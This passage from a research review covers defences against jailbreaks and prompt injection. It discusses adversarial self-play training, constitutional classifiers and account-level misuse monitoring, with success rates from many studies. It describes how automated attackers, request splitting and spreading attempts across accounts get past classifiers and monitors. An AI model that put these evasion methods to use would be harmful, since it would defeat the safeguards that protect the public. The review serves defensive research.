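The same team found that training against a stronger attacker protects the defender better. When both models started untrained, the defender won too easily, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one cut the defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak's fixed jailbreak prompts from 31.7% to 21.2%.

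### Attackers the model has not met

The best test of adversarial training uses an attacker that played no part in the training and can adapt to the retrained model. Three of the projects ran such tests on versions of Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Training | Attack not used in training | Kind of attacker | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train (fixed dataset) | ActorAttack | automated, multi-turn | 21.4% | 18.2% |
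| Self-RedTeam (one model, both roles) | X-Teaming | cooperating group, multi-turn | 88% | 80% |
| | PAIR | attacker and judge, single-turn | 30.5% | 18.5% |
| | AutoDAN | automated search, single-turn | 55.5% | 33.6% |
| AdvGame (two models) | PAIR | attacker and judge, single-turn | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| | TAP | attacker and evaluator, single-turn | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| | GCG | search using the target's internals | 61.6% | 25.3% |

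All the attacks used HarmBench requests. The two self-play projects have different base rates for PAIR, so their set-ups must differ, and only the change within each row is informative.

AdvGame's results are the most encouraging. The success rates of PAIR and TAP both fell by around four-fifths, even though the defender had not been trained against either attack. GCG's success rate fell less, as Paulus and colleagues expected, because GCG produces unreadable strings and they had trained the defender only against natural language. When they ran PAIR against a published version of the rival Self-RedTeam model, the attack still succeeded 37.2% of the time.

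In the table, only Self-RedTeam's row for X-Teaming has a cooperating group as the attacker. Liu and colleagues gave X-Teaming 50 requests, with ten plans for each and three turns per conversation. Its success rate fell from 88% to 62% on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 88% to 80% on the 7-billion one and from 76% to 66% on the 14-billion one. The last two drops amount to four and five requests and may be noise. X-Teaming normally gets seven turns and relies heavily on them, so at full strength it would probably have done better against all three models.

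The most likely reason is that Self-RedTeam trained its defender only on single messages. A defender can become good at spotting a disguised request and still fail when the request is split across several harmless-looking messages. XGuard-Train, a fixed dataset, protected a model of the same size much better against X-Teaming because it contained multi-turn attacks. AdvGame might do better than Self-RedTeam against such attacks, but its adaptive tests were all single-turn.

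The evidence that self-play generally beats training on a fixed dataset is weaker than self-play's supporters suggest. Liu and colleagues compared the two on Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model. On WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts, the harmful-answer rate was 74.2% before training, 50.5% after training on fixed prompts and 37.2% after self-play. On DAN, however, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.4% with fixed prompts and 10.6% with self-play. On the 7-billion Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts worked very slightly better on both DAN and HarmBench's ready-made attacks. So self-play's clearest advantage was on prompts from WildJailbreak, which also supplied its starting requests. The fixed prompts also seem to have been plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, which makes them a weak baseline.

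*DARWIN* (2026) gives a fairer comparison between fixed attack datasets and attacks generated during training, although it trains a guardrail rather than the model itself. The finished attacker produced one of the fixed datasets, with the same budget and number of examples as the self-play version. Generating attacks during training still gave a more robust guardrail. On families of attacks left out of training, attack success fell from 54% to 26% as the attacker's stock grew from 50 strategies to 200. When the stock stayed at 50, attack success was 49%. This shows that a growing stock of strategies helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from having more strategies and how much from having an attacker that responds to the guardrail.

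The same experiments show that a defence quickly becomes outdated. An attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage. If a developer stops the loop and releases the model, its guardrail will also become outdated as outside attackers keep learning.

Paulus and colleagues tested how much a learning attacker matters by training one defender against an attacker that learned only to format prompts correctly, not to jailbreak better. The rate of harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and from 10.3% to 15.0% on DAN, but barely changed on HarmBench. Two other design changes raised the WildJailbreak rate more, even though both attacker and defender learned in those runs. Replacing a judge that compares two answers with one that scores each answer separately raised it to 30.8%. Generating the training examples from the newest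 version of each model, instead of from a running average of recent versions, raised it to 49.5%.

Training both attacker and defender has also produced defences against indirect prompt injection that generalise to new attacks. The defender in *CoDeL* (2026) let through 8.1% of attacks from an adaptive suite not used in its training, compared with 18.9% for the next-best defence. However, the suite used the same underlying tasks as the training, so only the attacks were new.

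### Lost helpfulness

Adversarial training can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Researchers usually test for this with harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its prompts, produced an extreme case. Liu and colleagues found that it almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered also fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

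Self-play has milder side effects, though they vary by model. After AdvGame training, Qwen still complied with 94.4% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in WildJailbreak, down from 100%. Llama's rate fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. On XSTest, another set of harmless prompts, the same Llama model became slightly more willing to answer, so a developer who tested only on XSTest would have missed the problem.

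In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the defender trained against the stronger attacker also refused more harmless prompts. It complied with 88.8% of those in WildJailbreak, compared with 95.6% for the defender trained against the weaker attacker and 99.2% before training. Compared with the weaker attacker, the stronger one added about 10 points of protection on jailbreak prompts and about 7 points of refusals on harmless ones. The added protection may justify the added refusals for weapons questions but not for homework help.

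Private reasoning before each move reduced over-refusal in Self-RedTeam. The Llama model answered 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts without it and 85.2% with it. Also adding ordinary helpful conversations to the training raised this to 93.6%.

Those ordinary conversations also protect the quality of the model's answers. After pure self-play, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a strong reference model, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing in helpful conversations restored it to 38.1%, but the harmful-answer rate on WildJailbreak's jailbreaks rose from 27.2% to 37.2%. Self-play affects knowledge less. Qwen-2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, moved by less than two points in every self-play project that tested it.

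Training on fixed datasets can also make a model worse at other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen's accuracy was 70% after training with general data only, 63% with XGuard-Train and 33% with SafeMTData. Llama's accuracy hardly changed with either dataset, so learning to refuse does not always cause this loss.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, self-play took 44–48% longer than training on fixed prompts, but a full run took only two to four hours on four high-end processors. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, however, and deployed models are far larger.

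### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used the method on a commercial model. Its paper *GPT-Red*, published in July 2026, describes an automated red-teamer whose training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red is a single agent that plans an attack, writes it, tries drafts on the defender and revises them. Judge models may comment on the drafts, so the system has at most the two roles of PAIR. The paper is mainly about prompt injection, both the indirect kind and the direct kind, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions.

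In each training round, GPT-Red receives a task that a defender is carrying out, a place to insert hostile text and a goal, such as leaking private data. It may experiment on the defender before submitting a final attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if that attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it doesn't get the full reward if it abandons the task whenever it detects something suspicious.

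The validity checks restrict GPT-Red to attacks that an outsider could carry out. It can usually change only either one tool response, such as a web page, or a few unprivileged files. Programs and language models check each attack against these limits, and an invalid attack scores zero.

OpenAI first tried training its attacker, GPT-Red, against a single defender, but it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then used defenders with different strengths, so that GPT-Red had to find the particular weaknesses of each. In an early experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. This suggests that GPT-Red was not simply relying on one attack that worked against every defender, and the wider range of attacks is useful for training.

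The researchers compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers using scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. They removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, with one attempt and no access to the target, did about as well as the human red-teamers. It did better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. The researchers caution that people may still find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not.

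OpenAI then included GPT-Red's prompt injections in the training of GPT-5.6. It used the weaker half of one set of attacks for training and kept the stronger half for testing. The results were as follows:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition scenarios | GPT-Red, adapting to the model | under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain left out of training | automated, fixed in advance | the model resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
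| Original competition attacks | people, fixed in advance | none succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| One especially hard class of direct injections | a trained attacker, fixed in advance | the model resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

These are large gains, and the first test is tougher than ordinary use because it left out the safeguards that surround the deployed model. But the only adaptive attacker in the table is the one that helped to train GPT-5.6. Testing XGuard-Train with X-Teaming has the same problem. The human attacks avoid this problem, but the competitors wrote them in 2025 and could not adjust them to the new model. A new round of human attacks on GPT-5.6 would be better evidence than either. The paper also reports no over-refusal rate for GPT-5.6, although OpenAI built tests to measure over-refusal.

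GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, both in single messages and in conversations. A scoring guide measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker is trained to raise this score, and the defender is trained to lower it by refusing or giving only safe help. Two filters remove false successes. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for it in another form, since the answer would give the attacker no new information. The other rejects attacks that do not look like plausible conversations, which keeps training realistic but may leave the defender unprepared for the strange-looking prompts that some real attackers use.

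OpenAI acknowledges that it trained less against jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks than against prompt injection, and the paper reports no jailbreak success rate for GPT-5.6. The jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6 Sol described earlier, including *RedDarwin*'s success on every request, suggest that the resistance to prompt injection did not extend to jailbreaks.

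## How well do classifiers that screen prompts and answers hold?

Unlike adversarial training, a safeguard classifier checks prompts and answers without changing the model itself. The best classifiers have held up well through thousands of hours of human attacks while blocking very few harmless requests, but only on narrow subjects such as biological weapons. In February 2026 an automated attacker got past one of them. Researchers have also tested a group of cooperating agents against openly available classifiers, most of which barely reduced the group's success.

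### From written rules to a score

The best-documented classifiers are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how their training data is generated from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is permitted and what is not. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases these examples or disguises them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated red-teamer adds new attacks, some of them multi-turn. The training set also includes harmless requests from contractors. If a new danger appears, the developer can quickly edit the rules and generate new examples.

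The trained classifier scores each text by estimating the probability that it is harmful. The developer picks a threshold τ, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false alarms they would accept, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the guarded system could refuse at most 5% of single-message requests. For longer conversations, its refusal rate could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's.

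The false-alarm rate has to be this low because nearly all traffic is harmless. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.38% blocks 38,000 harmless exchanges, and one with a rate of 0.05% blocks 5,000. Even at the lower rate, if 100 of the ten million exchanges were attacks and the classifier caught them all, 98% of the blocked exchanges would be harmless.

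### Prompt, answer or exchange

A classifier that screens prompts can stop a request before the model starts to answer, which saves time and computing. Its weakness is that it reads only what the attacker wrote. A classifier that screens answers reads the material the attacker wants, but normally has to wait for the model to write it. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared classifiers in both positions and found that the same classifier always added more delay when it screened answers than when it screened prompts.

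Anthropic's answer classifier avoids most of the wait by scoring the answer while the model writes it. After each token it estimates whether the complete answer will turn out harmful. If s_t is the estimate after t tokens, the system stops the answer as soon as

max(s₁, …, s_t) > τ.

The maximum matters because the system cannot resume an answer it has cut off. One mistaken spike is enough to end a harmless reply.

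Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the prompt, for instance when they use a code set up in the prompt. An exchange classifier therefore checks both. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in small batches as it appears, each time together with the prompt and the answer so far.

### The first version, 2025

Anthropic's first prototype used separate classifiers for prompts and answers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months attacking it, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No single jailbreak produced answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One reported jailbreak seemed to, but it relied on a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after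 the classifier was triggered.

The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computing power and screened only for chemical weapons content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and computation rose by 23.7%. The prompts were fixed in advance, though, so the 4.4% does not apply to an attacker who can learn from being blocked.

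People who could learn from their attempts did better. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a classifier-guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants together spent around 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four had done so by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Another jailbreak was borderline universal, because its finder had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method to several questions.

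Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, which someone trying to make a weapon would not know. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them or investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

Sharma and colleagues have an argument for why partial success matters less. They picture a weapons project as a series of steps and give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one, based on their best red-teamer. The chance of detailed answers to ten steps in a row is then

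0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

This explains the focus on universal jailbreaks, but in the model, the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who already knows most of the steps needs help with only a few.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first attacked the older classifier design, and two kinds of attack got through. One scatters a harmful request among harmless material, so that no single piece looks suspicious, and the other gets the model to disguise its answer. Both made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally and 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. This did not reassure the researchers, because the gap between the two attacks' scores suggested that someone could find an attack that weakened the model less.

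The researchers replaced the classifier design in stages and had people attack each version. The table counts a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts by people | Found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
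| Older design, retrained | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of discovery but used 50% more computing. Four jailbreaks had obtained answers to all eight questions at half detail against the older design, after 27 hours on average. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

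The cascade brought the cost down. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage costs a little computing instead of annoying a user, so its threshold can be low. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one, which puts the total at

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

of the cost of running the large one on everything. More than half of the overall saving came from a newer, better-optimised classifier in the second stage. OpenAI also uses two tiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first tier for biological risks only decides whether the text is about biology at all.

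By then the small classifier accounted for 77% of the cascade's cost, so the next step was to replace it with something nearly free. As a model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score at token t = σ(w · a_t + b).

Here a_t stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so on an open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would add only about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

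A simple probe of this kind worked poorly until the researchers changed its training in two ways. They averaged the score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a block. They also gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, because many harmful conversations start with harmless text, and ordinary training would have raised the probe's scores on that text too.

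The probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

In the final system the probe monitors everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. That stage combines the two raw scores, before σ is applied:

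z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, as a trial alongside the live service, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing it and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the added computing as roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

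The savings are well established because they were measured on real traffic. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but most of that drop came before the new design. The retrained older system already had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on so few successful attempts. If the final system and the older design were equally easy to break, the final system would still have at most one success about 15% of the time by chance. One success in 198,000 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.024 per thousand, which is worse than the older design's measured rate. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but one person makes thousands of related ones, so the real uncertainty is larger. The systems also guarded different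 models, and the questions and the bounty terms changed partway through.

### An automated attacker gets through

The bounty results also leave out the strongest attackers. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described universal jailbreaks that a single, fully automated attacker found against both Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard of its bounty programme. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, warned both companies before publishing and withheld some details. Both companies have since added countermeasures.

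The attack cost only about $330 in queries against Anthropic's system, but it took months of research to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. It also took 660,000 queries, from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary customer who set off the classifier that often would probably have lost the account long before the attack finished. The human tests of the final ++ system were much smaller, with fewer than a third as many attempts.

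Zhu and colleagues tried the same attack in May 2026 on three newer models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's latest deployed classifier for biology failed to block 92–100% of 25 harmful prompts, though the exchanges it let through did not necessarily all contain a useful answer. The models lost less than 5% of their capability. Cunningham and colleagues had feared an attack that would get past the classifier without making the model much less capable, and one appeared within months.

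### Protection on a few subjects

All of Anthropic's results above concern weapons of mass destruction, and some cover only chemical weapons. Chemical and biological weapons make up only part of one of HarmBench's seven subject areas. A classifier trained on the weapons rules would let through a request for misinformation or harassment, because those rules don't cover them. Neither the 4.4% nor the single success in 198,000 attempts can therefore be compared with a success rate on HarmBench.

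Davies reports that jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers could write rules for more subjects, but each new subject has harmless questions close to it that the classifier may block by mistake. Even in the 2025 version, refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

### Classifiers anyone can download

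Most open classifiers try to cover the whole range. Meta's Llama Guard is the oldest well-known family, and *AprielGuard* (2025) describes Llama Guard 4 as a 12-billion-parameter model that screens images as well as text. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters, the user writes a policy and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it. It has no default policy, so the AprielGuard team had to write one to test it. Any success rate for gpt-oss-safeguard therefore depends on the quality of the policy as well as the model.

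*SelfGrader* (2026) compares several open defences on Llama-3-8B, using six sets of jailbreak prompts. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues tested most of the same defences on the same model and also used the X-Teaming attack, with 100 requests from JailbreakBench. The table gives the results for defences that screen the prompt. GradientCuff tests how the target's own refusals respond to small changes, rather than using a separate model, and it needs access to the target's internals.

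| Defence | Jailbreak prompts let through (*SelfGrader*) | Attack success, average of six sets (*SelfGrader*) | X-Teaming's success (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0% | 91% |
| Llama Guard (2023 version) | 70.1% | 9.2% | 91% |
| WildGuard | 39.0% | 6.3% | 96% |
| GuardReasoner | 24.1% | 4.5% | 92% |
| GradientCuff | 7.7% | 2.4% | 64% |

Llama Guard missed 70% of the prompts, but the attack success rate stayed below 10%, almost entirely because Llama 3 refused most of the prompts in the six sets without any help. Mia and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a defence by what it adds to the model's own refusals. By that measure, Llama Guard added less than one percentage point.

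The share of attacks that a classifier lets through can also mislead when the classifier screens answers. Wang and colleagues and *SelfGrader* both report that 6.1% of hand-written jailbreaks succeeded when Llama Guard screened answers. Wang and colleagues also report that Llama Guard let through 6.1% of the attacks, but *SelfGrader* reports 96.6%. *SelfGrader* most likely counts every answer that passed, including the model's refusals, which a good classifier should pass.

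A defence can easily block every jailbreak if it is allowed to block harmless prompts too. QGuard, another defence in the comparison, blocked every jailbreak but also nearly every harmless prompt. *SelfGrader*'s own method has a model grade each prompt twice, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign, and averages the two grades. It let through 2.5% of jailbreaks and blocked 1.9% of harmless prompts. Without the benign grade, it blocked 29.3% of harmless prompts, and without the malicious grade, it let through 48.5% of jailbreaks.

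Even a 1.9% false-alarm rate adds up over a long conversation. If false alarms were independent, a harmless exchange of ten messages would have a 17% chance of being interrupted, compared with 0.5% at the rate Anthropic reports. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different kinds of traffic, but it shows why a method that does very well on a benchmark may interrupt users too often in a product.

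### Has a classifier faced a cooperating group?

Open classifiers have been tested, and most did badly, as the last column of the table shows. X-Teaming, the four-role attack system, succeeded on 91 of 100 requests with no classifier and on 91 to 96 with the three that screened prompts. The small increases are probably noise. To the attacker, a blocked message looks like a refusal, and X-Teaming is built to rewrite refused messages and try again. GradientCuff did better, but it slowed the model considerably and blocked 8.3% of the ordinary instructions in one test set.

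*Conf-Guard* (2026) observes that most classifiers judge each message without using the earlier conversation. Wang and colleagues tested three that do take earlier context into account, each screening answers: Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner. X-Teaming's success rate was 95% or 96% against all three. Access to the history evidently isn't enough if the classifier never learned to recognise a slow escalation.

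Newer classifiers do somewhat better. *D-Judge* (2026) tested three, including Llama Guard 3, against X-Teaming and four other multi-turn attacks. The best, Qwen3Guard, cut the average success rate from 58.3% to 40.4%. *D-Judge* also proposes its own defence, which rewrites the model's answers without changing their meaning. X-Teaming still succeeded 17.0% of the time against this defence, more often than any of the other four attacks did.

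*SelfGrader*'s method may have done about as well. Averaged over X-Teaming, TAP and one other automated attack, its attack success rate was 40.33 points lower than Llama Guard's and 25.33 points lower than GuardReasoner's. In Wang and colleagues' results, those two classifiers average 50% and 35% on the same three attacks. Subtracting each gap from the matching average gives 9.67% both times, so *SelfGrader*'s comparison figures very likely come from those results. With 100 requests per attack, 9.67% would be 29 successes across all three, so X-Teaming's success rate could be at most 29%. That would be a big improvement on 91%, although the defence's designers also ran the test.

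Rahman and colleagues measured 67.2% for X-Teaming in the ATTCK-R experiments, but the only protection there was a safety prompt, so the result does not show how well classifiers hold.

Nobody has published a comparable test of Constitutional Classifiers. The evidence for them comes mostly from attacks by people, plus fixed sets of prompts and the one automated attacker, which worked alone. Anthropic's classifiers may have blocked some of Franco's two-role attacks on Claude, but his results don't distinguish blocks from other empty replies.

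A useful test would need to allow these groups many more messages than they normally get. X-Teaming's usual limit would allow 560 messages, not counting rewrites, for the eight questions in the ++ bounty. People needed 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk jailbreak in that bounty, so if X-Teaming found none in 560 messages, that would be only weak evidence that the classifier holds.

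## What can a provider learn by monitoring conversations and accounts?

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss an attack that would be obvious from the account's history. X-Teaming may send 70 messages about a single request, and the automated attack that got past Anthropic's classifiers in February 2026 sent 660,000 messages. A provider that keeps usage records can look for repeated attempts to find a jailbreak that works, even when no single message would justify a block.

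### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring usually has five steps:

1. Classifiers score each message or exchange and flag the suspicious ones. A flag does not have to block anything, so the threshold can be lower than for a block.
2. The provider joins the flags from one conversation, then from one account, and sometimes from several accounts that seem to belong together.
3. People read the flagged material and decide what the user was doing.
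4. The provider limits or bans the account.
5. Engineers patch the weakness, for example by training a classifier on the attack.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes much the same sequence, except that the company's investigators also try to identify who is behind the activity. Their leads come from detection tools, outside partners and public sources.

Human review is the hard part. Attacks are so rare that most flags, like most of a classifier's blocks, are false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are attacks, and that a monitor flags 90% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless conversations. The share of flags that are real is then

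90 / (90 + 0.001 × 9,999,900) ≈ 0.9%.

At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 840 hours to find 90 attacks. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for even half of the flags to be real attacks.

Joining the flags makes the problem much easier, because an automated search needs many attempts. If the monitor has an independent 10% chance of flagging each of 40 attempts, it flags at least one of them with probability

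1 − 0.9⁴⁰ = 98.5%.

One flag is still weak evidence, since about 4% of harmless accounts with 40 conversations would also get one. But if the provider acts only on accounts with three or more flags, it catches 78% of the attackers and only about one in 100,000 of those harmless accounts. The real gain is smaller because false alarms are not independent; a toxicologist, for example, may set off the same false alarm every working day.

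All of this depends on linking the attempts. If the attacker spreads them over 40 accounts, about four of the accounts get a single flag each and look like any of the 10,000 false alarms, so the three-flag rule catches nothing. The rule also fails if the attacker develops a jailbreak somewhere else and uses it only once, because the provider doesn't see the attempts that led to it.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

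Some attackers divide a harmful request into pieces so that no single piece is flagged. In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to build a bomb. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) use the case in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* to argue that a provider has to examine a user's questions together.

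Researchers wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong. A weak model then split each question into innocent-looking parts, put them to a stronger model and combined the answers. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly and 13.3% under PAIR, while splitting the questions raised the share to 50.6%. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, since the weak model could always pick an option at random.

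The pieces were also harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the pieces. After training on examples of each, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

The proposed remedy was a buffer for each user. A classifier scores every query, the system keeps the 30 most suspicious, and a model reads them together. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when a 70-billion-parameter model read the buffer, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model. An attacker who mixed in many harmless queries could still raise the false-alarm rate considerably for every classifier tested.

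Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, keep a different kind of record. Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. After each session, a model marks which of those components the assistant's answers supplied, as a row of ones and zeros. If v_j is the row for session j, the user's record is

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR v_n.

Once a component is in the record it stays there, and harmless sessions add nothing. Magnet flags the user when the record covers a large enough share of any attack on the list. This makes it hard to hide an attack among other messages. When the researchers repeated one session's messages 25 times, the share of attacks that Magnet caught fell from 73% to 66%, while a rival that keeps only the 20 most suspicious messages fell from 59% to 43%. However, Magnet misses any attack that no expert has broken down in advance.

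### When the attacker changes accounts

Magnet follows one user ID, and Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker keeps using it. They suggest providers could also link accounts by payment method, device or network address, but have not tested this.

Other monitors link conversations by their content. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one such monitor to stop a cooperating group. A supervising model received a hacking exercise, divided it into what looked like routine engineering jobs, and gave each job to a separate GPT-5.2 agent without telling it the purpose. The supervisor alone solved none of the exercises in a difficult set, but with the agents it solved 37–40%. A standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught nearly every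 attack that was divided into steps within a single conversation.

The new monitor groups conversations with similar meanings across all users. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious material, a second model reads the most suspicious items together. About 99% of requests never reach that stage, so most users notice no delay.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) use no account data in *TwinGate*. They trained one model to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even when their topics are as different as wiring and fertiliser. A second, unmodified model measures ordinary similarity and keeps the first from flagging harmless people who merely share a topic.

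| Monitor | What it joins | Who attacked it | Attacks caught | False alarms | Attacks caught without joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet (Isak and Dressman) | sessions of one user | scripted attacks that did not adapt | 75.0% | 3.6% of harmless cases | 44.6%, with 1.8% false alarms |
| Online monitor (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues) | similar conversations from all users | a supervisor and its agents | 65.8% | 1.47% of conversations | 55%, with equal false alarms |
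| TwinGate (Sun, Li and colleagues) | similar requests, with no account data | machine-divided requests | over 76% | under 0.2% | – |

Magnet's false-alarm rates are calculated here from its published precision and recall, which exactly match a test set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases. On that balanced set, about 95% of its flags were correct. At the same rates, if one account in 10,000 belonged to an attacker, Magnet would correctly flag 75 accounts in a million and wrongly flag roughly 36,000.

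The online monitor's result in the table comes from a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. When the ratio was ten to one, the monitor caught 81–87% of the attacks. In the example of 10 million conversations, the ratio was 100,000 to one, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues acknowledge that their method's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

TwinGate has by far the lowest false-alarm rate, but its lead author, Bowen Sun, has since published a strong reason for doubt. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three accounts that each ask for one piece of a harmful task. The accounts could belong to three strangers or to one attacker who will combine the answers. The provider sees exactly the same messages in both cases, so no analysis of the messages can distinguish them.

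A provider can still use account age to help tell attackers from harmless people who ask for those pieces, if the harmless people have long-standing accounts and the attackers use new ones. This advantage provably disappears once attackers can retry and see which requests get through.

The tests of this argument used 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality that the attacks needed. A monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies tested stopped the attacks within these limits. On kinds of task new to the defences, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time at the first attempt and always by the second.

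The two studies' results probably differ because they used different harmless requests. TwinGate's came from general collections of instructions, and few of those instructions would have asked for the same thing as an attacker. For its stricter measure, the later test used only harmless requests that closely matched an attacker's. This is the harder case, and the one that matters for someone with a legitimate reason to ask. Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a provider needs something beyond the messages, such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for opening new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

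### Catching the search for a jailbreak

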